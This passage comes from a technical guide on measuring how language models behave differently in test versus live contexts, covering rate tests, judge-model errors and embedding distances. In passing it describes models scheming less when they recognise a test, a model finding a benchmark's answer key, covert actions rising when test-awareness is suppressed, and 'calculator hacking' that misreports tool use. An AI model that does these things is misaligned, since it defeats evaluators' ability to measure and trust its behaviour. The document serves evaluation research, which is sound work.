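Published flip rates also measure different things. Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if its runs don't all get the same label, so the rate grows with the number of runs. If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.1, the labels differ in 18% of pairs of runs and 41% of sets of five. Huang and Zhang count a flip when the model changes the answer it gave earlier in the conversation, and they subtract the rate at which it does so without pushback from the user. They object that an ordinary flip rate counts correcting a mistake and abandoning a right answer as the same event. If the task has a right answer, the analyst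 can report the two kinds of flip separately.

### Testing paired responses

When each item has one response in each context, the standard test for a difference in rates is McNemar's test. It uses only the items whose two responses are classified differently. If the context has no effect, each of these items is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the test checks whether the split is more uneven than fair coin tosses would be likely to produce.

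Suppose a study has 200 items, of which the model refused 22 only in A and 8 only in B. The rate difference is $(22-8)/200 = 0.07$, and the exact two-sided p-value for a 22–8 split is 0.016. The other 170 items don't affect the p-value. With 2,000 items and the same 30 changes, it would still be 0.016, although the rate difference would be only 0.007. With five or fewer changed items, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 even if they all changed in the same direction, so detecting a difference in a rare action often requires a very large set of items.

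The test accounts for the direction of each change, which makes it much more sensitive than a flip count, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases with one response per condition. The test detected the effect 94% of the time when every probability rose by 0.10, but rejected the null hypothesis only 5% of the time when half rose by 0.10 and half fell by 0.10. The flip rates were almost identical, at 12.2% and 11.7%. A study that might contain opposite effects therefore needs repeated responses to each item.

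### Actions that never appear in the sample

The most serious actions are often so rare that the sample contains none, but zero events in $n$ runs doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, independent runs all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, is standard in drug safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature has discussed it since 1975. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact values: 29 clean trials bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. The running example has 20 runs per context, and 20 clean runs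 still allow a rate as high as about 14%.

If the model never takes the action in either 1,000 test runs or 1,000 live-use runs, the rate in each context could still be anything up to 0.3%. The two rates might be equal, or they might differ by a factor of a hundred. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 incidents a day. If the 1,000 runs cover only 20 tasks, the 0.3% limit applies to the average over those tasks and is much weaker evidence about other tasks.

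Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides by comparing two hypotheses, one with a given rate of harm and one with half that rate. For a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate. For a rate of 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as probable. Similarly, if a model takes some action in 0.1% of live uses, 520 clean test runs give almost no evidence on whether the test label halves that rate. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% with 80% probability takes about 23,500 independent responses per context.

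A published "0%" may be a small nonzero rate that was rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) states that without a denominator or a rounding convention, the figure doesn't establish that no events occurred. Reporting the counts, such as 0 of 1,000, solves this problem and lets readers compute the limit themselves.

### The Evaluation Differential

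Vishwarupe and colleagues give the gap between test and live use a formal definition. For a task $x$ and a behaviour, let $P_T(x)$ be the model's average score over a range of test-like contexts, and let $P_D(x)$ be its average over contexts that resemble ordinary use. The *Evaluation Differential* is

$$\mathrm{ED}_x = P_T(x) - P_D(x)$$

and averaging it over tasks gives the differential for a whole test set. (They also define a version divided by the spread of the scores.) For a yes-or-no behaviour it is the rate difference, with test minus live use fixing the sign. In the running example, the differential is 0.25 for refusal and −0.15 for compliance, so a model has a separate differential for each behaviour. It is a signed measure, and opposite effects on different tasks cancel.

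The main formal result is that an average score over a mixture of contexts can't determine the differential, which is the difference between the behaviour's rates in the two contexts. The proof uses two hypothetical models. One always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in live use, while the other shows it half the time in both. If half the prompts come from each kind of context, both models score 0.5, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Adding prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't distinguish the models, because the average combines the two rates into one number.

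The average limits the differential when the behaviour is rare or nearly universal. If half the prompts come from each context and the average is 0.05, the two rates sum to 0.10, so the differential can't be larger than 0.10 in either direction. Most benchmarks use only test-like prompts, so they measure only $P_T$ and don't provide even this limit.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the risk with a scheming evaluation. Suppose the model schemes in 5% of test runs, and a developer claims on this basis that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, because the model schemes less when the context looks like a test, then

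$$P_D = P_T - \mathrm{ED} = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$$

and the claim is false by a wide margin. Any differential below −5 points would be enough to break it. The 20 points are an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement.

The framework has been applied only retrospectively, to published incidents. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research benchmark and found its answer key. The public report doesn't compare the model's score with its performance on matched ordinary queries, so the differential is unknown. The closest case comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, in which suppressing the model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert actions. This is good evidence that test awareness lowers the measured rate of covert actions, but a test without that reasoning may still differ from deployment in other ways. Vishwarupe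 and colleagues therefore describe the case as a risk that the safety claim fails in deployment, and don't estimate a deployment rate.

### Replayed conversations and live use

Unlike those incidents, the study by Williams and colleagues has rates from both before and after a release, because OpenAI can measure both. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response, and had the new model write a replacement. A grader model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements and, after the release, in the new model's real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases.

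Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 (92%), while OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7 (54%).

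The correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because the behaviours range from a few cases per 100,000 responses to several hundred, and predictions can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still rank them roughly correctly. A stricter test compares the simulation with a simple forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$). It had a smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

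The largest error for GPT-5.4 depends on whether errors are measured as ratios or differences. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 322. That is only 2.5 times the prediction, but the difference is 195 cases per 100,000, compared with 33.5 for calculator hacking.

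The errors in these forecasts could come from the replayed conversations, which were from the previous model's deployment, or from the replay software, which differed from the live product's. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the result with its real traffic. This comparison is more relevant to a context effect because only the surrounding software differed. This software difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the replay and production sampling pipelines, which they say they have since fixed.

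OpenAI states that its experiments can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has about a 37% chance of containing no cases.

Rates in live use also vary over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of the variation. An experimenter who compares test results with live traffic should therefore check several separate weeks, because the gap between the test and one week may be no larger than the gap between that week and another.

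## Differences scored by a judge model

Every rate in the previous section depends on deciding which responses count as refusals. Studies with thousands of responses usually leave that decision to a *judge*, a language model or classifier that labels or scores responses. Judges make mistakes, and if those mistakes differ between the two contexts, they can hide a real difference in the model's behavior or create an apparent one where the model behaved the same way.

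### Labels, scores and side-by-side comparisons

The simplest judge reads one response at a time and gives it a label, such as "refusal" or "compliance". The share of responses with each label in each context is then used to calculate the rate differences described earlier.

A judge can also score each response on a scale. In *JANUS* (2026), the judge scores a sentence 1 if its wording favours an institution's goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. The analyst usually subtracts one context's mean score from the other's. Scores capture differences of degree that labels miss, but the mean treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to one from 4 to 5, and it ignores changes in spread. If every response in context A scores 3, while half of those in B score 1 and half score 5, the means are equal but the total variation distance between the two sets of scores is 1.

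A side-by-side judge reads one response from each context and picks the one that shows more of some property, such as caution. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this set-up estimates a win rate, while grading responses separately estimates a rate for each set. For a yes-or-no property, with ties split evenly, A's win rate is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_A - p_B)$$

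In the running example, a perfect judge asked which response is closer to a refusal would pick A's in 62.5% of pairs. Side-by-side judging can detect differences too small to change a label, but it can't replace measuring the refusal rates, because rates of 0.60 and 0.35 give the same win rate as 0.30 and 0.05.

Judges that compare two responses side by side also tend to favour one based on its position. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known faults of judge models. Suppose the judge picks whichever response it reads first 10 percentage points too often. If A's response always comes first, A wins 72.5% of pairs in the running example, and it would win 60% if the contexts didn't differ at all. Collecting more pairs would reduce the random error but not this bias. The remedy is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. A then wins 72.5% of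 the time when it comes first and 52.5% when it comes second, which averages to the correct 62.5%. The average is exact only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Some analysts count a win only when the judge picks the same response in both orders and treat everything else as a tie, which is stricter but shrinks the measured difference.

### Keeping the context from the judge

The judge should rate each response without information about which context it came from, because that information could affect the rating. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) compares this to clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often don't know which treatment each patient received. In the paper's experiment, a language model agent answered a question, read statements from six supposed peers, and answered again. Six judge models then rated the same final answer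 twice, once with the peers' statements and once without. Seeing the statements shifted the judges' ratings in different directions, so the peers' influence looked larger with some judges and smaller with others.

A single sentence in the prompt can change a judge model's scores. Gupta and colleagues gave three judge models 1,520 fixed responses and varied only a line about what the scores would lead to. Normally, a judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of borderline harmful responses as unsafe. When told that high scores would get the evaluated model deployed to millions of users, it labelled 23.3% as unsafe. This was the largest shift among 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence, but 58 of the 72 shifts were zero or towards leniency. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so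 reading the reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem. These sentences concerned what would happen to the evaluated model, and a plain test label might have a smaller effect.

Blinding the judge mostly means giving it the task and the response without the line that sets the context. When the judge needs background to understand a response, it should get the same background for both contexts. The judge in *JANUS* needs the institution's goal, so it receives that goal for every sentence, including those from a model that had no goal.

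A response may still reveal its context. If a model writes "since this is a safety evaluation, I will decline", removing the label from the judge's prompt doesn't hide the context from the judge. The experimenter can measure the effect by deleting such remarks from copies of the responses, judging the copies, and counting how many verdicts change. The experimenter can also add the remarks to copies of responses from the other context and count again. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses a similar count to measure how judges react to explanations of unfamiliar terms. The edited copies are only for testing the judge, because the remarks may be part of the behaviour under study.

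### How judge errors change the difference

Let $p$ be the true refusal rate in one context. The judge's *sensitivity* $Se$ is the probability that it recognises a refusal, and its *specificity* $Sp$ is the probability that it correctly labels a response that isn't one. The judge reports refusals from two sources, the real ones it catches and the other responses it mislabels:

$$\tilde p = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p) = (Se + Sp - 1)\,p + (1 - Sp)$$

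If both contexts have the same sensitivity and specificity, the final term cancels when we subtract:

$$\tilde p_A - \tilde p_B = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_A - p_B)$$

Equal error rates therefore shrink the difference by a constant factor, Youden's $J$. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, $J$ is 0.85. The measured refusal rates in the running example become 0.56 and 0.3475, and the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.2125. The difference keeps its sign as long as $J$ is positive. If $J$ is 0, the measured rate is the same whatever the model does. In the running example, detecting the smaller difference takes about 40% more data.

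Judge errors distort ratios much more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the model takes some action in 0.2% of responses in A and 0.1% in B, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The judge would flag 1.18% of responses in A and 1.09% in B, mostly false alarms, so the reported ratio would be 1.08 instead of the true value of 2.

Unequal error rates can create a difference from nothing. Let the true refusal rate be 30% in both contexts and the sensitivity 0.90 in both, but let the specificity be 0.95 in A and 0.85 in B:

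$$\tilde p_A = 0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.305$$

$$\tilde p_B = 0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 0.70 = 0.375$$

The judge reports 7 more refusals per 100 responses in B, although the model refused equally often. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives the general formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\tilde p_A - \tilde p_B = J_B\,(p_A - p_B) + (Se_A - Se_B)\,p_A - (Sp_A - Sp_B)(1-p_A)$$

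The last two terms are the distortion. Together they can't exceed the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between contexts, so if each gap is at most 3 points, the distortion is too. A distortion of that size can still reverse the sign of a small effect. In Schultzberg's example, a product change raises the true success rate by 2.0 points to 65%, but the judge is 3 points worse at recognising successes after the change, so the measured effect is −0.25 points. Collecting more data narrows the error bar but doesn't remove the distortion.

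Blinding the judge doesn't guarantee equal error rates in the two contexts. If the model refuses in one blunt sentence in context A but declines halfway through a long, friendly answer in context B, a blind judge would probably miss more of the refusals in B. But because a blind judge applies the same rule to both contexts, its labels can differ beyond sampling noise only if the texts differ. If the judge sees the context and this biases its verdicts, even the permutation test can't correct the problem, because the verdicts are already biased when the analyst shuffles them.

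### Checking the judge with human labels from both contexts

Vishwarupe and colleagues' requirement of measurement invariance also has a formal version. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) quotes a 1993 definition by Meredith, under which the distribution of the measurement $X$ depends on the true property $\xi$ and not on the group $g$:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

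For a judge with yes-or-no labels, where the groups are the two contexts, this means equal sensitivity and equal specificity.

To check whether the judge's error rates are the same in both contexts, the experimenter draws a random sample of responses from each and has people label them without seeing the context or the judge's verdicts. Comparing the human labels with the judge's gives a sensitivity and a specificity for each context. Human labels from only one context can't show whether the judge behaves differently in the other. With 100 human-labelled non-refusals per context, the gap between specificities of 0.95 and 0.85 is about 2.4 standard errors, so a sample of that size would often detect it. Detecting a 3-point gap in sensitivity at values near 0.90 takes far more data, about 1,600 human-labelled refusals per context for an 80% chance at the 5% level. Most studies can therefore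 rule out large differences in the judge's error rates, but not smaller ones that still matter when the measured effect is only a few points.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each group and the difference between the two, though he compares two models rather than two contexts. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.094 for answers from a Gemma model and 0.382 for answers from a Qwen model, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. One model's responses in two contexts should usually be more alike than two models' responses, but this isn't guaranteed. Equal values of $J$ aren't sufficient either, as Fiedler says. A sensitivity of 0.90 with a specificity of 0.95 gives the same $J$ as 0.95 with 0.90, but at a true rate of 30%, the first pair gives a measured rate of 30.5% and the second 35.5%. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is safer.

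The same labels can also correct the rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the error formula for $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{\tilde p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the invented example, this correction turns 30.5% and 37.5% back into 30% and 30% when it uses each context's own error rates. If the analyst measured the judge's error rates only in A and used them for both contexts, B's corrected rate would be 38.2%, and the false gap would grow from 7 points to 8.2. Fiedler found a real case of this in the biology data, where sharing one model's error rates gave a high-confidence estimate with the wrong sign. Dividing by a small $J$ also magnifies every error in the inputs.

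*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids that division. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average score over all responses in a context and subtracts the judge's average error on the responses that people also labelled. If the judge classifies 37.5% of responses in B as refusals, but its refusal rate on the labelled sample is 7.5 points higher than the human rate, the corrected rate is 30%. In the synthetic experiments in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), significance tests corrected this way had false positive rates near 5% under several kinds of judge bias.

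For scores on a scale, the equivalent check is to test whether the judge is stricter in one context than in the other when the quality is the same. *Rating the Raters* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing called differential rater functioning, which tests whether a rater is biased towards particular conditions or groups. Another useful check is to have the judge score responses of known quality. Guerra and colleagues gave their judges answers known to be correct, and the judges rated these answers 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when also shown the benchmark's answer.

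### Burnat and Davidson's pilot

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, May 2026) is a pilot study that used a blind judge to compare test framing with live-use framing, then repeated the judging with a different model. It used two versions of each of 20 tasks, which ranged from requests for malware to a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. Each version appeared in three framings, which described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. Each prompt got seven responses, one at temperature 0 and six at higher temperatures, for a total of $20 \times 2 \times 3 \times 7 = 840$ responses per checkpoint (a saved version of a model).

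The main judge was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It received only the task and the response, not the framing, and chose one of four labels: refusal, harmful compliance, off-topic, and "prompt-template completion", where the tested model continues writing instructions instead of answering. Burnat and Davidson didn't test whether the responses revealed the framing.

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had these shares:

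| Label | Evaluation | Live use | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 59.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Prompt-template completion | 36.8% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Harmful compliance | 3.6% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Off-topic | 0.4% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The evaluation framing raised refusals by 11.8 points compared with the neutral framing ($p = 0.007$). Most of this increase replaced template completions, which fell by 8.2 points, while harmful compliance fell by only 2.8 points. The judge was also instructed to count an empty response as a refusal, and about half of this model's responses to the more harmful tasks were empty. The model's output did change, but the rise in refusals is weaker evidence of increased caution than it appears.

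Refusal rates differed by 4.3 points between evaluation and live use, which was not significant ($p = 0.141$). Harmful compliance was 3.6 points lower under evaluation ($p = 0.024$). It was lower on six of the 20 items and the same on the other 14. An exact test on those six items gives $p = 0.031$. This finding is based on very little data, since 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses came from one item.

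The other checkpoints mostly moved in the opposite direction. The table shows the rate under evaluation minus the rate under live use, in percentage points, with p-values in brackets.

| Checkpoint | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | +4.3 (0.141) | −3.6 (0.024) |
| OLMo-3 7B base | −10.7 (0.011) | +5.7 (0.055) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −19.6 (0.001) | +17.5 (0.005) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | −7.1 (0.093) | 0.0 (0.844) |
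| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | −15.0 (0.003) | +12.1 (0.003) |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | −8.9 (0.054) | +9.3 (0.005) |

The base checkpoint is OLMo-3 before assistant training, so the reversal between the first two rows suggests that this training changed how the model responds to the evaluation framing. Llama-3.1 8B was much more compliant under evaluation than in live use, and the 70B version showed a weaker difference in refusals and none in harmful compliance.

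Burnat and Davidson judged all 5,040 responses again with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels responses safe or unsafe. They measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.24 for Llama-3.1 70B to +0.42 for OLMo-3-Instruct. It was 0.24 for Llama-3.1 8B and below 0.1 for the remaining three checkpoints.

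The judges disagreed largely because Qwen labeled responses by whether they helped with the harmful task, while Llama Guard labeled them by whether they contained unsafe content. Qwen would label a response like "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable" a refusal, but Llama Guard would label it unsafe because it mentioned the topic. Llama Guard also marked 45% of empty responses as unsafe, apparently based on the request alone, and Burnat and Davidson had to overrule those labels.

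OLMo-3-Instruct still had its lowest rate of harmful responses under evaluation, 2.5 points below its rate in live use. But most of the differences between model families disappeared. With Qwen's labels, the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful compliance differed significantly from OLMo-3-Instruct's in three of the four other instruction-tuned checkpoints. With Llama Guard's labels, only Llama-3.1 8B still differed ($p = 0.036$). Llama Guard has no label for refusal, so the large refusal differences in the table still depend on one judge. Kappa alone can't show which judge is better, and the pilot has no human labels to check either one against.

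The evaluation framing mentions safety as well as testing, so either could be responsible for the differences. Burnat and Davidson planned to test whether the framing changed the responses more than paraphrasing the task did, but deferred that test to a larger study with 480 items. Their regression adjusts only for a consistent difference between the first and second versions of each task, so it doesn't show how much a typical rewording changes the responses to one item.

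### Rewording the judge's prompt

Changing a judge's instructions can alter its verdicts even if the model stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Prompts that differed only in surface wording accounted for up to 20.1 points of that range. The judgments varied most on copyright requests, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase does harm, and not at all on harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

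A context comparison uses the same judge prompt on both sides, which removes some of this variation. Zhang's published rates show how much could remain when two sets of responses differ. The gap in harmful rate between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 was positive under all 12 prompts but ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were closer, with GLM-5's rate 2.1 points higher under one prompt and 1.8 points lower under another. These are comparisons between models, but a context effect of two or three points could also reverse under a different judge prompt.

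The effect of rewording also has to be separated from the judge's own randomness. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of each prompt at a temperature close to 0. Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several sets of ratings) was 0.89 when the prompt was unchanged. It averaged 0.40 across reworded prompts, compared with 0.80 in a study of human annotators who received the same rewordings. But at temperature 0.7, kappa was only 0.39 across repeated runs of a single prompt, so a study that rewords the prompt at an ordinary temperature could easily mistake noise for an effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeated runs. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest for ratings on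 an ordered scale, at 0.181, compared with 0.057 for the task with the next-largest loss.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats every full paraphrase of a judge prompt as a new instrument that needs its own reliability check. Averaging the verdicts from several prompts takes less work and made judgments considerably more stable in Subasic and colleagues' experiments, but it won't remove a bias that all the prompts share. The experimenter should write the prompts before seeing any results. For a context comparison, the most informative figure is probably the range of the A–B difference across prompts. If the sign of the difference depends on the prompt, the data don't support a claim about direction.

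### Letting a model propose the differences

All the set-ups so far require the experimenter to decide in advance what to look for. A judge that labels refusals won't report that the model became more formal or started adding warnings. An alternative is to have a language model read samples from both sides, describe how they differ, and then test that description on new responses. Zhong and colleagues developed methods of this kind for comparing collections of text, and a method called VibeCheck applies the idea to language models. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add stricter testing:

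1. Group related prompts and collect responses from both sides to every prompt.
2. Split the prompts in each group in two, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same half.
3. Show a model about 20 pairs of responses from one half and have it write a hypothesis about how the two sides differ.
4. Give the hypothesis to another model together with a single response from the other half. Without knowing the response's source, this model scores from 0 to 100 which side the response fits better.
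5. Test whether the scores separate the two sides, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.

As with TV, the split keeps chance differences from counting as findings. The correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to 5%. Pope and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well a hypothesis separates the two sides. The AUC is the probability that a random response from one side scores higher than a random response from the other, so 0.5 is chance.

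Their method compares an original model with an altered one, but one of their experiments is close to a context comparison. They ran a Gemini model with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, using 36 personas and four runs for each. The prompts were about other topics, but in every run at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. The mean AUC was 0.94. A persona is a strong manipulation, and a line that mentions a test would probably be much harder to recover from the outputs.

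The method also produced very few findings where little had changed. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed the test in any of three runs. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual passages, about 10 of 50 passed, with a mean AUC of 0.59. The hypotheses that passed described a tendency to leave answers incomplete or get facts wrong. The choice of prompts therefore determines which differences the method can find, and a null result on one set of prompts is weak evidence about other sets.

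A hypothesis can be accepted when only part of it is true, because descriptions often combine several traits. For example, "more formal, more cautious and more likely to cite sources" can pass the test because of the citations alone. To use a description as a measure, the experimenter should split it into separate claims and have a blind judge label fresh responses for each one. To compare two contexts, the experimenter also has to remove the line that sets the context from the prompt, because Pope and colleagues show the scoring model the prompt along with each response, and that line would reveal which context the response came from.

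## Distances between embeddings of the responses

Rates and judges both require a person or model to name a property before measuring it. Embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together for similar texts, avoid this step. For example, *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two embedding models that each turn a response into a vector of 768 coordinates. The responses in context A form one cloud of points and those in context B another, and a distance between the clouds measures the context effect. This single number can reveal an unexpected change but doesn't show what changed.

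### Pairs across contexts and pairs within them

The usual distance between two vectors is the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. The simplest way to compare two sets of embeddings is to average this distance over all pairs of one response from A and one from B. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines a semantic distance between two models this way. But the average is above zero even when the context has no effect, because two responses to the same prompt usually differ.

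The *energy distance* corrects for this by subtracting the distances within each context. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the vectors of two independent responses from A, $Y$ and $Y'$ those of two from B, and $d$ the distance between two vectors:

$$\mathcal{E}(A,B) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,Y) - \mathbb{E}\,d(X,X') - \mathbb{E}\,d(Y,Y')$$

Suppose two responses from A are 0.20 apart on average, two from B are 0.24 apart, and a response from A and one from B are 0.30 apart. The energy distance is $2 \times 0.30 - 0.20 - 0.24 = 0.16$. If the contexts were identical, all three averages would be equal and the energy distance would be zero.

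*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) does the same with similarities. It uses a *kernel*, a function $k$ that is large when two vectors are similar:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the two measures are equivalent, so every energy distance has a matching kernel. If $d = 1 - k$, the 1s cancel and the two formulas give the same number. The similarities in the example are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.70, and $0.80 + 0.76 - 2 \times 0.70$ is again 0.16. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) uses $d = 2(1-k)$, which doubles the value but gives the same test decisions. Some papers take the square root, which turns 0.16 into 0.40, so published values are comparable only if the definitions match.

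The *distance between means* averages the vectors in each context and measures how far apart the two averages are. Its square is the squared MMD with the dot product as the kernel.

All three measures are unsigned, so resampling noise inflates them if the analyst includes each response's comparison with itself. Hu and colleagues prove that, with $R$ responses per context, the inflation is the sum of the variances in A and B, divided by $R$. With cosine distance, these variances are the average within-context distances. The example's 0.16 would become 0.18 on average with 20 responses per context and 0.27 with four. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias, as in the distinct-pair correction for labels.

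Analysts should also report the three averages separately, because the within-context averages show whether the model's responses are more uniform in one context. In the example, they are slightly more uniform in A (0.20 against 0.24). *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly measures the energy distance between a model's responses and human ones before and after training, and splits the change into the change in distance between human and model responses and the change in how much the model's own responses vary.

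### What cosine distance misses

Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, so we can scale every vector to length 1 first. The distance is then $1 - x \cdot y$, and the average dot product of two independent responses is the dot product of their means. Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the mean vectors. The energy distance becomes

$$2(1 - \mu_A \cdot \mu_B) - (1 - \|\mu_A\|^2) - (1 - \|\mu_B\|^2) = \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

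which is just the squared distance between the means. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use the energy distance to score how much each word of a prompt affects the responses. They wanted a measure that captures different moments of the distribution, such as its spread as well as its mean, but with cosine distance it captures only the mean.

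A change in spread alone therefore has little effect on the energy distance. Unit vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so a wider spread gives a shorter mean vector. Suppose both means point the same way, with length 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. The average distance between two responses from the same context nearly doubles, from 0.19 in A to 0.36 in B, but the energy distance is only $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$.

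An energy distance computed from cosine distances does not detect a change in only the direction of the spread. For example, responses in A might vary in tone and those in B in level of detail. Suppose half of A's vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and half are (0.8, −0.6, 0), while half of B's are (0.8, 0, 0.6) and half are (0.8, 0, −0.6). The contexts have no vector in common, so the total variation distance is 1. But both means are (0.8, 0, 0), so the energy distance is zero.

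Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance solves the problem and gives an energy distance of 0.50 for these four points. *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019) states that the Euclidean version is zero only if the two distributions are equal. According to *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017), this also holds for any power of Euclidean distance strictly between 0 and 2. For unit vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so its exponent is 2, just outside that range.

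Kernels with the same property are called *characteristic*. The most common is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. If $\sigma$ is very large, the kernel is almost a linear function of squared distance, so the MMD again depends mostly on the means. If $\sigma$ is very small, every response resembles only itself. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) sets the bandwidth from the median distance between pairs in the pooled sample. Hu and colleagues set it on separate calibration prompts, which is better for a study with many items because every item then has the same scale.

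The choice of kernel made little difference in comparisons between models. Hu and colleagues tried to identify which of 115 model checkpoints had produced a set of responses. They were right 81.29% of the time with the Gaussian kernel and 80.37% with the distance between means. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 models and finds a rank correlation of 0.98 between a Gaussian-kernel MMD on individual tokens and a mean distance on whole responses. Neither study compares contexts, though, and a test label could plausibly make responses more uniform without changing their average embedding much. Euclidean distance takes almost no extra computation, so I see little reason to use only the cosine version.

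### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

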